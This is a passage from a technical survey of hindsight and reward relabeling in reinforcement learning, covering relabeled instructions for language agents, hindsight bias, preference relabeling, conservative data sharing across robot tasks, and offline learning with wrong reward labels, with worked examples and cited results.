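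The researchers trained three small models on 16,000 instructions and tested them on seven benchmarks. Relabeling beat ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded the fraction of constraints met in all 21 comparisons. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 71.2% to 79.1% with the ordinary method and to 83.6% with relabeling. The margin was only half a point for the strongest of the three models. Replaying failures chosen at random still beat the ordinary method in 20 of the 21 comparisons, so the gain did not come only from careful selection. The same language model judged the constraints that code could not check, such as style, in both training and evaluation, so part of the improvement on those constraints may reflect that model's biases.

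Agents that use websites and software tools need a more thorough rewriting of the instruction. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, gives the example of an agent that compares seven suppliers but finds only one just above the price limit. The agent failed to find an affordable supplier, but it compared prices correctly. Ding collected 3,000 failed attempts and 500 successes on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and kept 200 other tasks for testing. A filter discards attempts with serious reasoning errors. One language model then writes a request that each remaining attempt fulfils, and a second, independently trained model checks it against the record of the attempt. The procedure produced 2,144 new training examples for about three dollars.

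Ding then trained several models, including Qwen2.5-7B, on different versions of the data:

| Training data for Qwen2.5-7B | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original requests | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Relabeling with random requests | 20.4% |
| Full relabeling method | 26.5% |

Relabeling failures raised the score 8.7 points above training on successes alone. Relabeling them with random requests still raised it by 2.6 points, so only about 6 of the 8.7 points came from choosing requests that fit. Repeating the process with new failures helped less each time, raising the score to 27.9% and then 28.2%.

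Ding also had three annotators check a sample of the new labels. They judged 97.1% of the 137 pairs accepted by both models to be valid, compared with 94.1% when only one model did the checking. Without the confidence threshold, 15% of the accepted labels were wrong and the trained model's success rate fell to 22.3%. Labels accepted by both models are usually valid, but they aren't guaranteed to be correct, unlike the labels for the box on square 3. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint with two benchmarks.

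*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) checks a new instruction by running the agent again on the relabeled task, then writes lessons from the results into a shared knowledge base. Relabeling raised the share of successful examples from half to about two thirds and improved success rates on all of the paper's benchmarks.

In *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) let the language model rewrite the steps as well as the goal. In one attempt, an agent exploring a set of rooms failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star. The language model wrote directions to the star, which were saved in the agent's memory for later tasks. Average reward was 80% higher than for a basic agent without this memory. But in a simulated office where the agent had to question colleagues, an older method that saves general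 reflections on each attempt gave more accurate answers.

Rewriting the steps removes the main safeguard of relabeling, that the recorded behaviour really happened. Hu and colleagues therefore gave the agent 40 of the rewritten plans to follow. It reached the goal in 34 cases. In four of the six failures it departed from the plan, and in the other two the plan contained an impossible step.

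## When does hindsight relabeling teach false values?

Hindsight relabeling can make an unreliable action look reliable. The algorithm chooses the new goal after seeing how an attempt turned out, so an action that reached a place by luck enters the buffer as a success. When the same action misses that place, the attempt is relabeled with some other goal. Every reward is correct, but the records together overstate how often the action works. Researchers call this hindsight bias, after people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it.

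### A lucky throw

Suppose a robot's goal in each attempt is to put a ball into a particular one of ten boxes. The robot can carry the ball there, which takes four steps and always works. Or it can throw the ball, which takes one step and lands it in one of the ten boxes at random. Putting the ball in the right box earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Carrying has a value of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Throwing succeeds 10% of the time, so its value is 0.10.

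The robot makes 1,000 throws, 100 for each box. For every throw, the algorithm stores the original record and four copies whose goal is the box where the ball landed. About 100 of the balls land in box 1, so the buffer holds these records of throwing with box 1 as the goal:

| | Records | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal was box 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Relabeled with box 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 410 |

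The critic's estimate settles at the average recorded reward, 410/500 = 0.82. The robot therefore throws the ball instead of carrying it, and misses nine times out of ten. More throws would not correct the estimate, because they would add records in the same proportions. With only one relabeled copy per throw, the estimate would be 110/200 = 0.55 and the robot would still carry the ball. But Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results with four or eight copies.

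### Why determinism matters

Blier and Ollivier (2021) proved in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that hindsight relabeling has no such bias in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The bias arises because the new goal reveals something about what happened. If the algorithm relabeled a throw with box 1, the ball must have landed there. In a deterministic environment, the goal adds no information about the next state beyond what the state and action already give. Relabeling changes how often the critic trains on each combination of state, action and goal, but not which next state follows. The earlier box-pushing example was safe because a firm push always moved the box one square.

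The theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other and has some chance of trying every action. Under these conditions, the average hindsight update is a correct Q-learning update, and learning can settle at the true values. With a finite number of states, these are the only values at which it can settle. The theorem does not guarantee that a neural network will reach them, because training on off-policy data can still diverge.

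Blier and Ollivier also show how to make the method fail in any environment with finitely many states, by adding an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Hindsight relabeling will overestimate this action's value for every goal. In an environment with 100 states, the action has a 1% chance of reaching any given state. With four relabeled copies per original record and every goal used equally often, the chance estimated from the buffer would be about 80%.

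In their experiments, the agent moved through a four-dimensional space that wrapped around at its edges. When the freezing action was available, the hindsight method learned to choose it every time, while ordinary Q-learning with the goal as an input learned to reach its goals. Without the freezing action, hindsight relabeling learned fastest, even though every move included some noise. The method can therefore still work with a little randomness. It is most likely to teach false values when whether an action reaches the goal at all depends on chance.

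The paper proposes an unbiased alternative that does not choose its training goals from what the agent later achieved. This method handled the freezing action, but it could not learn to push a box with a robot arm, a task that hindsight relabeling solves easily. Blier and Ollivier suggest that this is partly because its updates have high variance.

### Giving lucky outcomes less weight

*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) kept the hindsight goals and corrected for the bias with importance sampling, which weights each record by the true probability of its outcome relative to how often that outcome appears in the data.

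Weighting alone would not fix the throwing example, because the relabeled records for box 1 contain no misses to weight. USHER therefore draws some of its goals at random. Let α be the share of random goals. Let p be the probability that hindsight would select a given goal after this state and action, and p′ the same probability once the next state is known. The weight is

W = p / (αp + (1 − α)p′)

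Suppose the algorithm relabels half of the 1,000 throws with random boxes and the other half with the boxes where the balls landed. For box 1, the first half supplies about 50 records with 5 hits, and the second supplies 50 hits, for a total of 55 hits and 45 misses. Before the ball lands, p = 0.1. After a hit, p′ is 1, so the weight is 0.1/0.55 ≈ 0.18. After a miss, p′ is 0, so the weight is 0.1/0.05 = 2. With these weights, the hits count as 10 records and the misses as 90, which gives the true success rate of 10%.

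In a real task, the algorithm has to learn these probabilities. USHER's critic takes two goals as inputs, the one the policy is pursuing and the one used to calculate the reward, and the algorithm relabels only the second. Another output of the same network estimates how likely the agent is to reach each goal later in the attempt. Very large or small weights make learning erratic, so the researchers limited their range. Performance was best when weights stayed between about 0.77 and 1.3. In the throwing example, those limits would leave the estimated success rate at 42%, so the practical version removes only part of the bias.

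USHER took fewer bad risks in the experiments. On a small grid, the ordinary hindsight method took a short path through an area with a 75% chance of disabling the robot, while USHER took a longer, safer path with a higher expected reward. In a driving simulation, the ordinary method learned to run a red light, while USHER learned to wait. In a simulated ball-throwing task with a 50% chance of wind, the robot succeeded 75% of the time with USHER and 55% without it. USHER also matched the ordinary method on three deterministic robot arm tasks, though each USHER update needed about 2.5 times as many network evaluations.

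The evidence from a physical robot is weaker. The robot had to drive to a goal when its usual short route might be blocked. In simulation, USHER succeeded nearly every time and the ordinary method about half the time. On the real robot, USHER reached the goal in 6 of 10 trials and the ordinary method in 4 of 10, which is too few trials to establish a difference. The correction also assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. In the throwing task, the wind was fixed at the start of each attempt and hidden from the robot. USHER underestimated its rewards there, although it still performed better.

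An earlier heuristic, *ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018), makes the rewards on relabeled records numerically larger than those on original ones. Lanka and Wu attribute the bias to a different source, relabeling's assumption that the policy would have chosen the same action if given the new goal. The larger rewards are meant to push the policy towards those actions. ARCHER learned faster than the ordinary method on two simulated robot arm tasks, although the ordinary method sometimes caught up later.

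ARCHER does not correct for luck. In the throwing example, doubling the reward on relabeled records would raise the estimated value of throwing from 0.82 to 1.62 without adding any misses. Simulated arms usually respond to the same action in the same way, so the faster learning probably had little to do with lucky outcomes.

### Relabeling a preference

Relabeling can also teach false values even when luck plays no part, if it leaves the critic with too little variety to learn from. This can happen in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent balances aims such as running fast and saving energy. Each step earns a separate reward for each objective, and a user supplies a preference, which is a list of weights that add up to 1. Suppose a step earns 3 for speed and −1 for energy use. Its total reward is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−1) = 2.2 if speed gets 80% of the weight, but −0.2 if speed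 gets 20%. The policy and critic take the preference as an input, so one agent can serve many users.

Preference relabeling replaces the requested weights with the trade-off that the agent achieved. In September 2026, Bonin and colleagues reported testing this with four algorithms on nine simulated tasks, most involving walking or running robots. They used at least 15 runs for each of the 36 combinations and measured the average return across many preferences. Relabeling reduced performance in 19 combinations, made no clear difference in 16 and improved performance in one. In the worst case, a running task with a simulated cheetah, the average fell by four standard deviations.

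The relabeled rewards are correct here too, since a program can compute the weighted sum for any preference from the stored rewards. But the critic may train on too narrow a range of preferences. Suppose a hopping robot falls over after a few dozen steps, whatever trade-off the user requested. Its short episodes all achieve a similar balance of speed and energy, so relabeling gives them nearly the same preference. The critic learns about that preference and has to extrapolate to all the others. Bonin and colleagues call this preference coverage collapse.

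The researchers measure the damage as abandoned preference mass, the share of preferences for which the agent earns less than 90% of what it would have earned without relabeling. This share averaged 69% in the settings where relabeling did harm. It is calculated from the same final returns used to measure harm, so it describes the damage more than it explains it. Better evidence about the cause comes from a hopping task in which the researchers varied how many transitions they relabeled. Relabeling a quarter or half of them did no harm. Relabeling three quarters lowered performance by about half a standard deviation, and relabeling all of them lowered it by 3.5 standard deviations.

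### A fault in the formula, and the test for noise

Part of the harm in early tests came from the formula for turning achieved rewards into weights. The standard version changes negative numbers to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1, so rewards of 3 for speed and −1 for energy become weights of 100% and 0%. Because energy use is a cost, its reward is always negative, and the relabeled preference never gives it any weight. On four tasks with such costs, between 86% and 100% of the new labels either put all the weight on one objective or weighted every objective equally.

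Bonin and colleagues fixed this by rescaling each reward to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values for its objective. If speed rewards range from 0 to 10 and energy rewards from −5 to 0, a speed reward of 3 becomes 0.3 and an energy reward of −1 becomes 0.8, so the weights become 27% and 73%. For one algorithm on a four-legged walking task, the fix eliminated a loss of 1.4 standard deviations. It did not help on a two-objective hopping task, where few rewards were negative. All results for the 36 settings use the corrected formula.

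Another possible cause was noise in the labels, because a single step is a poor guide to the trade-off achieved over a whole attempt. The researchers tested this by calculating labels from all the remaining rewards in the attempt, but this recovered only 7% of the lost performance on the hopping task. The critics' prediction errors were also smaller with relabeled preferences than with requested ones in 34 of the 36 settings. The critics had learned the achieved trade-offs well, whereas noisy labels would have made their predictions worse.

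Short failures accounted for much of the harm on the hopping task. Not relabeling attempts shorter than 200 steps recovered 61% of the loss. But the cheetah and swimming tasks, which never end early, were among the worst affected. Changing how the buffer stored or deleted records did no detectable harm, and neither did relabeling with random preferences. Some of these tests were too imprecise to rule out a small effect, however.

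### Keeping most of the requested preference

The repair is to blend the two preferences:

new weights = 0.75 × requested weights + 0.25 × achieved weights

If the agent always achieves a 90% weight on speed, full relabeling trains the critic only at 90%. With the blend, requests from 0% to 100% become weights from 22.5% to 97.5%, so the critic still trains on most of the range. Bonin and colleagues used the same untuned blend in every setting. It met their criteria for recovery in 16 of the 19 harmed settings, and abandoned preference mass fell from 69% to 6%. The losses in the other three had been small to begin with.

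Here are some of the results for two of the algorithms, CAPQL and GPI-PD, in standard deviations above or below the same algorithm without relabeling:

| Task and algorithm | Full relabeling | 25% blend |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, GPI-PD | −4.03 | −0.51 |
| Two-objective hopper, CAPQL | −3.48 | −0.35 |
| Swimmer, GPI-PD | −2.87 | +0.51 |
| Humanoid, CAPQL | +0.12 | +0.08 |
| Four-legged walker, GPI-PD | +1.03 | +2.42 |

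Blending did better than simple dilution would predict. On the two-objective hopping task, even a half-and-half blend recovered nearly all the performance lost to relabeling, and on the four-legged walker the blend beat both full relabeling and no relabeling. In most of the settings that relabeling harmed, blending only brought performance back to about where it would have been without relabeling, so the main case for using it is the four-legged walker. Blending also made one previously unaffected setting worse, and all the tasks had only two or three objectives.

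### A design that reported gains

Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They added relabeling to CAPQL and tested it on six tasks, with five runs of each method. The average return across preferences rose on four tasks, including an increase from 323 to 1,613 on the humanoid task. Hypervolume, which measures how good and how varied the available trade-offs are, rose on five tasks, but only three of those gains were statistically significant. It fell by about a third on the cheetah task.

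The two studies disagree about the same algorithm on the same two-objective hopping task. Shianifar and colleagues report a higher average return with relabeling, while Bonin and colleagues found a loss of 3.5 standard deviations. The results probably differ because the methods put different preferences in the buffer. Bonin and colleagues describe storing relabeled copies beside the originals, but they report the same loss on this task as when they relabeled every transition.

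Hindsight Preference Replay stores every transition with its requested preference and adds up to four copies with random preferences close to it. When the attempt ends, it can add one more copy with preference weights based on the achieved returns. With two nearby copies, for example, only one record in four would carry the achieved trade-off. The critic therefore keeps training on a wide range of preferences, as it does with the 25% blend.

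The method also passes negative returns through a smooth function instead of setting them to zero. The function turns −1 into 0.31 but −10 into about 0.00005, so a large cost would still get almost no weight. For tasks with strongly conflicting objectives, an optional filter rejects new preferences that fit the achieved returns poorly. Shianifar and colleagues did not report testing the two kinds of copy separately, so the gains may come entirely from the preferences close to the requested one.

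## Which experience from other tasks should be reused?

Training on a stored step can make an agent worse at a new task even when the step is labeled with the correct reward for that task. In multi-task offline reinforcement learning, each task has its own fixed dataset, and a program can relabel any of these datasets with another task's reward. The simulated walker of Yu and colleagues has datasets for running forward, running backward and jumping. Apart from a tiny penalty for effort, the reward for running forward is the walker's forward speed. The reward for jumping is ten times the height the body has gained, minus the walker's forward or backward speed. A forward stride at speed 2 that lifts the body by 0.05 therefore earns 2 as running and 10 × 0.05 − 2 = −1.5 as jumping. Both rewards are exact, but whether the stride helps the walker learn to jump depends on how the learner uses it.

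### Why an offline learner stays close to its data

If the critic greatly overrates an action that the data do not contain, an offline learner cannot try the action to correct the estimate. The policy then moves towards whichever actions the critic overrates most.

Most offline methods guard against this by penalising departures from the recorded behaviour. In general form, they look for the policy π that maximises

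J_D(π) − α D(π, π_β)

Here J_D(π) is the policy's return estimated from the dataset, π_β is the mixture of behaviour in the dataset, D measures how far π and π_β diverge, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a 2020 method, applies the penalty by lowering the critic's values for actions that the policy favours but the data rarely contain.

Adding another task's data changes π_β, so the penalty pulls the policy towards different behaviour. Suppose that in a certain crouched position, all 100 records in the jumping data show the walker pushing off, and the running data add 2,800 records of it leaning forward. For the jumping task, the critic correctly values pushing off 2 points higher than leaning forward. If α is 1 and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the best policy chooses each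 action in proportion to π_β exp(Q). That policy always pushes off with the jumping data alone, but with the pooled data the odds of pushing off are e² to 28, or about 21% of the time.

### The walker experiment

Yu and colleagues trained the walker with CQL, either on each task's own data (no sharing) or on all the data with relabeled rewards (full sharing). They tried three combinations of datasets. "Mixed" data came from the replay buffer of an agent early in training, "mediocre" data from a partly trained policy, and "expert" data from a fully trained one. Each pair of numbers gives the result with no sharing, then with full sharing.

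| Data | Average return on the three tasks | Return on jumping | Divergence for jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed for all tasks | 1,300 → 1,113 | 1,603 → 1,225 | 3.6 → 15.9 |
| Mediocre for all tasks | 285 → 748 | 351 → 776 | 5.6 → 21.3 |
| Mixed for forward, mediocre for backward, expert for jumping | 927 → 781 | 1,575 → 885 | 3.1 → 27.5 |

The divergence column compares the policy learned from the jumping data alone with the behaviour in the data before and after sharing. It shows how unusual good jumping becomes in the pooled data. In the last row, the jumping task had only 5,000 expert transitions, and sharing added about 28 times as many from the running tasks.

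Yu and colleagues attribute the lower return to this divergence, but a larger divergence does not always lower the return. In the middle row, the divergence nearly quadrupled, yet sharing more than doubled the return on jumping. The jumping data were mediocre, so a policy lost little by moving away from them. Across all three combinations, sharing helped on five of the nine tasks.

### What the guarantee depends on

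A lower bound on the learned policy's true return, J(π\*), explains how sharing can work in both directions. With high probability,

J(π\*) ≥ J(π_β) − c/(1 − γ)² × E[√(D(π\*, π_β)/n(s))] + α/(1 − γ) × D(π\*, π_β)

where c is a constant, n(s) is the number of records for state s, and E is an average over the states and actions that the learned policy would visit.

- **J(π_β)** is the return of the behaviour in the data. Adding thousands of strides to a set of expert jumps lowers it, because strides score badly as jumps.
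- **The square-root term** is the possible loss from having too few records. More records in the relevant states reduce it, and more divergence increases it. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so scarce data are especially costly in long tasks.
- **The last term** is the improvement over the recorded behaviour. The learner moves away from π_β only if the estimated gain covers the penalty, so a large departure implies a large estimated gain.

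In the expert jumping case, the measured divergence rose 8.8 times. If D in the bound rose as much, n(s) would also have to grow 8.8 times to keep the square-root term from changing. The whole dataset grew 29 times, but many of the new records show positions that a good jumper never enters. The bound describes the worst case and its constant is unknown, so it cannot be used to predict the fall from 1,575 to 885. It does show that a selection rule has to balance the quality of the added behaviour, its divergence from the learned policy, and the number of useful records.

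### Selecting transitions by conservative value

The simplest rule would accept another task's transition only if it reduced the divergence. Yu and colleagues tried this and found it too cautious, since it ignores the benefits of more data and better behaviour. Their main method, Conservative Data Sharing, selects transitions by their estimated value for the target task:

1. Train a critic with pessimism, so that its values are low for actions the data do not support.
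2. Take a transition from another task and replace its reward with the target task's reward.
3. Use the critic to estimate the value of the recorded action for the target task.
4. Compare this score with a threshold, which is a chosen percentile of the critic's scores for the target task's own data.
5. Add the transition to the target task's training data if its score reaches the threshold.
6. Update the critic and policy on the enlarged dataset, then repeat the selection.

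The score can be written as

Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − α (π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1)

If the policy takes an action 80% of the time and the data contain it 20% of the time, the critic subtracts 3α from its value. If those percentages are reversed, the critic adds 0.75α. A transition therefore scores well if it leads to high reward on the target task and the policy does not choose its action far more often than the action appears in the data.

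In practice, the algorithm gives each transition a weight instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Let Δ be the score minus the threshold. The weight is

w = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/τ))

where τ is a running average of Δ, usually kept within set limits. With τ = 10, a transition 20 points above the threshold gets a weight of 0.88, one exactly at the threshold gets 0.5, and one 20 points below gets 0.12. In the experiments without camera images, half of each training batch came from the task's own data and half from other tasks.

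### Results in simulation

The table compares the method with full sharing, no sharing, and an offline version of relabeling by inverse reinforcement learning. The walker used the third combination of datasets above. In the maze tasks, a four-legged robot had to reach one of several goals, and the researchers had randomly assigned its recorded attempts to goals.

| Tasks | No sharing | Full sharing | Inverse-RL relabeling | Conservative Data Sharing |
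|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, average return | 927 | 781 | 975 | 1,014 |
| Doors and drawers, success | 33% | 59% | 33% | 70% |
| Medium maze, success | 22% | 23% | 9% | 37% |
| Large maze, success | 13% | 17% | 1% | 23% |
| Picking and placing from images, success | 61% | 66% | 71% | 75% |

The walker's average rose mainly because its return on running forward went from 590 to 1,058. On jumping, selection avoided most of the damage from full sharing, but its return of 1,418 was still below the 1,575 from the expert data alone. The advantage over inverse-RL relabeling in the picking and placing tasks is also uncertain, because each method had only three runs and the confidence intervals overlap.

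Sharing helped most on the doors and drawers, where the agent earned a reward only for completing the task and two of the four datasets had just 2,000 transitions. For opening the door, the method gave an average weight of 0.46 to data from closing the door, 0.10 to data from opening the drawer and 0.02 to data from closing the drawer. The weights differed less for closing the drawer, with 0.35 for drawer data and 0.22 to 0.26 for door data.

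The researchers also tested the rule on these tasks with BRAC, an offline method that penalises divergence directly. The average success rate across the four tasks was about 51% with selection, 40% without sharing and 36% with full sharing. The benefit of selection is therefore not specific to CQL.

Like any rescoring, the method needs a reward function that a program can apply to old data. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call this a strong assumption and examine what happens when data from other tasks get a reward of zero instead.

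### A critic that selects its own training data

The critic in Conservative Data Sharing trains on the transitions it selects. The weight w multiplies both the critic's prediction errors and the terms that make it pessimistic, so an inflated value could lead the critic to select more of the experience it already overrates. The training objective shows that this loop exists, but the claim that it can do harm is an inference, not an experimental result.

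Suppose the robot has to open the door, and the critic wrongly assigns a high value to gripping the drawer handle. Gripping the handle helped open the drawer, and the drawer data contain many examples of it. Relabeling gives each example the correct reward of 0 for opening the door, but the critic's estimate for the state after the grip stays high.

Selecting these examples would raise the score of gripping the handle even further. If the policy grips the handle half of the time and gripping makes up 10% of the data, the critic subtracts 4α from that score. If selection raises gripping's share of the data to 40%, the critic subtracts only 0.25α, so the score rises by 3.75α although no reward has changed.

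Selection could also remove the evidence against the error. The drawer data include what happened after each grip, usually a pull on the drawer. If the critic correctly gives that pull a low value for opening the door, the rule gives those records little weight. The value of the state after the grip may then depend on actions that few of the selected records cover. This resembles the missing step in the key-and-lamp example, except that here the selection rule removed it.

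Several features of the method work against such a loop. The threshold comes from the same critic, so an error that raises all values equally admits no extra data. Weights never reach zero, so rejected steps keep some influence. In the experiments without images, the target task's own data make up a fixed share of each batch, although in the walker and maze experiments the algorithm applied the weights to those data half the time. The very low weights for most drawer data in the door-opening task suggest that no large error of this kind arose there. A direct test would inflate the critic's value for one useless intermediate state and measure whether the weight on transitions leading to it grew or shrank during training.

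### Sharing data between physical robots

*MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) trained a single network for 12 tasks, such as lifting a plastic carrot or placing an object on a particular part of a plate. Seven robot arms and earlier data collection supplied nearly 800,000 attempts over 16 months. A success detector, an image classifier applied to the final scene, gave each attempt a reward of 0 or 1 for each relevant task.

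The researchers tested three ways of sharing the attempts and two ways of sampling them. Balanced sampling gave every task an equal share of each batch and kept the proportion of successes and failures constant. The percentages are average success rates on the physical robots, with 100 attempts per task.

| Tasks trained on each attempt | Random sampling | Balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 32% | 55% |
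| All tasks | 21% | 35% |
| Tasks using the same skill | 46% | 58% |

Sharing each attempt with every task did worse than not sharing attempts at all. Kalashnikov and colleagues attribute this to dilution. A failed attempt to lift a carrot is also correctly labeled a failure at placing an object on a plate, but it teaches the robot little about placing. Thousands of such failures crowd out the near misses, which could teach it what separates success from failure. They therefore grouped the tasks by hand into lifting and placing, and shared attempts only within each group.

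Much of the improvement in the table came from balancing, which by itself raised the average from 32% to 55%. Sharing within skills then added 3 points. Sharing helped more on the six tasks with the least data, raising their average from 42% to 50%.

Failures from related tasks can be useful. A policy trained on 12,000 successes and 4,600 failures lifted a plastic sausage in 3% of attempts. The full system lifted it in 39%. It was trained on the same successes plus many failures from other lifting tasks, and in many of those failures the robot picked up the wrong object. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra failures, because the full system also learned 11 other tasks and used balanced sampling.

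Detector errors can assign data to the wrong task. On images from a robot left out of training, the detector for lifting the milk box classified 9% of unsuccessful outcomes from other tasks as successes. If 1,000 such attempts contained 20 real milk lifts, the detector would return about 88 false successes and 19 true ones. The researchers labeled about 5,000 images per task and kept labeling unfamiliar scenes by hand as the robots encountered them.

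Yu and colleagues later compared sharing rules in a simulation of this robot setup and got a different ranking. Sharing everything gave a success rate of 66%, compared with 62% for the hand-made skill groups and 61% for no sharing. This may be because their tasks did not include the general task of lifting any object, which supplied about 635,000 of the real attempts and dominated the pool. Whether full sharing hurts seems to depend on how balanced the data is as well as how similar the tasks are.

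### Scoring an archive with reward sketches

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to assign a reward to every step of an attempt, whereas a success detector scores only the end. In reward sketching, a person watches a recorded attempt and draws a curve showing how close the robot is to completing the task. The researchers fitted a reward model to between 585 and 1,201 sketched attempts per task, then used it to score their archive, including data from other tasks and scripted random movements.

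A policy trained this way lifted a green block in 80% of standard trials and stacked it on a red one in 60%. Training only on each task's own data reduced both success rates to 0%. Removing only the random movements left the lifting rate at 80% for familiar blocks but reduced it from 50% to 20% for blocks the robot had never seen. Each test used only ten starting positions, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the effect of using task data alone is large.

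These results seem to conflict with the expert jumping case, where other tasks' data did serious damage, but the learners were different. Cabi and colleagues used no pessimism and no penalty for choosing actions outside the data, so the critic could learn from poor attempts what happens after bad actions without the policy being pulled towards those actions. This explanation is an inference, although the researchers considered varied data essential to their method's success. They also drew a quarter of each batch from the target task, which limited how much the other tasks' data could dilute it.

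Early policies often exploited "delusions", the researchers' term for cases where the learned reward model gave high rewards to unwanted behaviour. People then sketched rewards for some of the attempts that showed the fault, and the researchers retrained the reward model and the policy. This usually took two or three rounds per task.

### Keeping bad attempts and marking them

A more recent approach keeps poor attempts in the training data and labels them as poor. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. People mark whether each attempt succeeded. A value function then learns to predict the negative of the number of steps left before success, with a very low value for failed attempts.

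The system uses these predictions to calculate each recorded action's advantage, which is how much better the attempt went than expected after that action. Suppose the value function predicts that 40 steps remain at one point in an attempt and, ten steps later, that 25 remain. The robot has used 10 steps to get 15 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage is 40 − 25 − 10 = 5. If the advantage is above a threshold set for that task, the training example includes the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Human corrections are always labeled positive. The policy learns from both kinds of example, and the researchers give it the positive label when they run the robot.

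After each round of data collection, Amin and colleagues retrain the value function on all the data for the task and recompute the labels. They restart both the value function and the policy from their pre-trained versions each time, which they found useful for avoiding drift. On folding varied laundry and making espresso, the full method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rates. It also outperformed a version of PPO trained on the same robot data. Those gains include the effects of new attempts and human corrections, so they do not measure relabeling alone.

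The value function here cannot exclude evidence from its own training data, as the critic in Conservative Data Sharing might. It learns from the recorded outcomes of whole attempts, and an attempt stays in the data even if it gets a negative label. A wrong label can still teach the policy a bad action, and that policy will influence which attempts the robot makes next.

This relabeling takes place within a task. An attempt at folding a shirt gets a new estimate of how good its actions were for folding the shirt, not a reward for making coffee. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) also pools attempts at a given task, collected from 96 robots running different versions of a policy, with operators judging the outcomes. *VLRLA* (2026) still relabels across tasks. It can give stored robot attempts a different written instruction and score them with the reward for that instruction. It uses the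 relabeled attempts to build training histories in which performance improves over time, so that the model learns to adapt to an unfamiliar task.

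## Can offline learning succeed with wrong reward labels?

An offline agent can learn a task well from a dataset in which every reward is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) kept the recorded behaviour in standard datasets but replaced the rewards with either zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. Agents trained on these versions often did better than the behaviour in the data, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards.

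### Zero, random and reversed rewards

Fifteen of the datasets came from D4RL, a widely used offline benchmark. They record a simulated one-legged hopper, two-legged walker and cheetah, each with the task of running forward. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from the many policies an agent used while training to that level, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of medium and expert policies.

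The table gives average scores over ten runs for ATAC, an offline algorithm with a mathematical guarantee of pessimism.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | True rewards | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 14.8 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
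| Cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The hopper's true reward is higher when it stays upright and moves forward, so the reversed reward penalises both. The hopper trained with the reversed reward still scored 91.5 on the medium data. The labels mattered more on the medium-replay data. On the cheetah's medium-expert data, all three wrong labels gave worse results than the recorded behaviour.

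Li and colleagues also tested four other algorithms. PSPI, which has a similar guarantee, usually performed well with wrong rewards too. The Decision Transformer, which learns to choose actions that fit a requested return, gave nearly the same results with every kind of label. IQL was less reliable, and CQL seemed to fail badly. On the walker's medium data, CQL scored 81.4 with true rewards and 2.0 with zeros. But the wrong-reward datasets also left out the steps in which the hopper or walker fell. When the researchers removed those steps and kept the true rewards, CQL scored 2.1, so the missing steps are enough to explain its failure. ATAC scored 88.1 on the hopper's medium data in the same check, so removing the falls accounts for only part of its improvement there.

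The other 15 datasets came from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot arm tasks. Each dataset held 110 attempts by a scripted policy, 100 of them with added noise. The researchers tested the trained agents on new goals. On a peg insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards and 92% with reversed ones, while a policy that imitated the data succeeded 58% of the time. On the hand-insert task, however, replacing the true rewards with zeros cut ATAC's success rate from 80% to 36%.

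### Why survival can look like success

A pessimistic algorithm assigns low value to places where the data run out. Suppose every reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The worst possible return is then −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, and the algorithm uses this value for anything that follows the last recorded step. A hopping robot has a true reward of 0.5 per step, and its record stops if it falls. These are the values of three kinds of attempt under wrong labels:

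| Attempt | Zero rewards | Reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Falls after 2 steps | −8.1 | −9.05 |
| Falls after 20 steps | −1.2 | −5.6 |
| Keeps hopping | 0 | −5 |

With zero rewards, falling after two steps has a value of 0.9² × (−10) = −8.1. The ranking is the same with reversed rewards because running out of data lowers the value more than any sequence of bad labels does. So the agent learns to keep hopping, even though none of the labels rewards it.

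Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. It differs from imitation because it depends on where a recorded action eventually leads. An imitator of the medium hopper data copies actions that lead to falls as well as actions that don't, and it scored 53.3. The recorded attempts lasted 457 steps on average, while ATAC trained with every reward set to zero stayed up for 999.7 of a possible 1,000.

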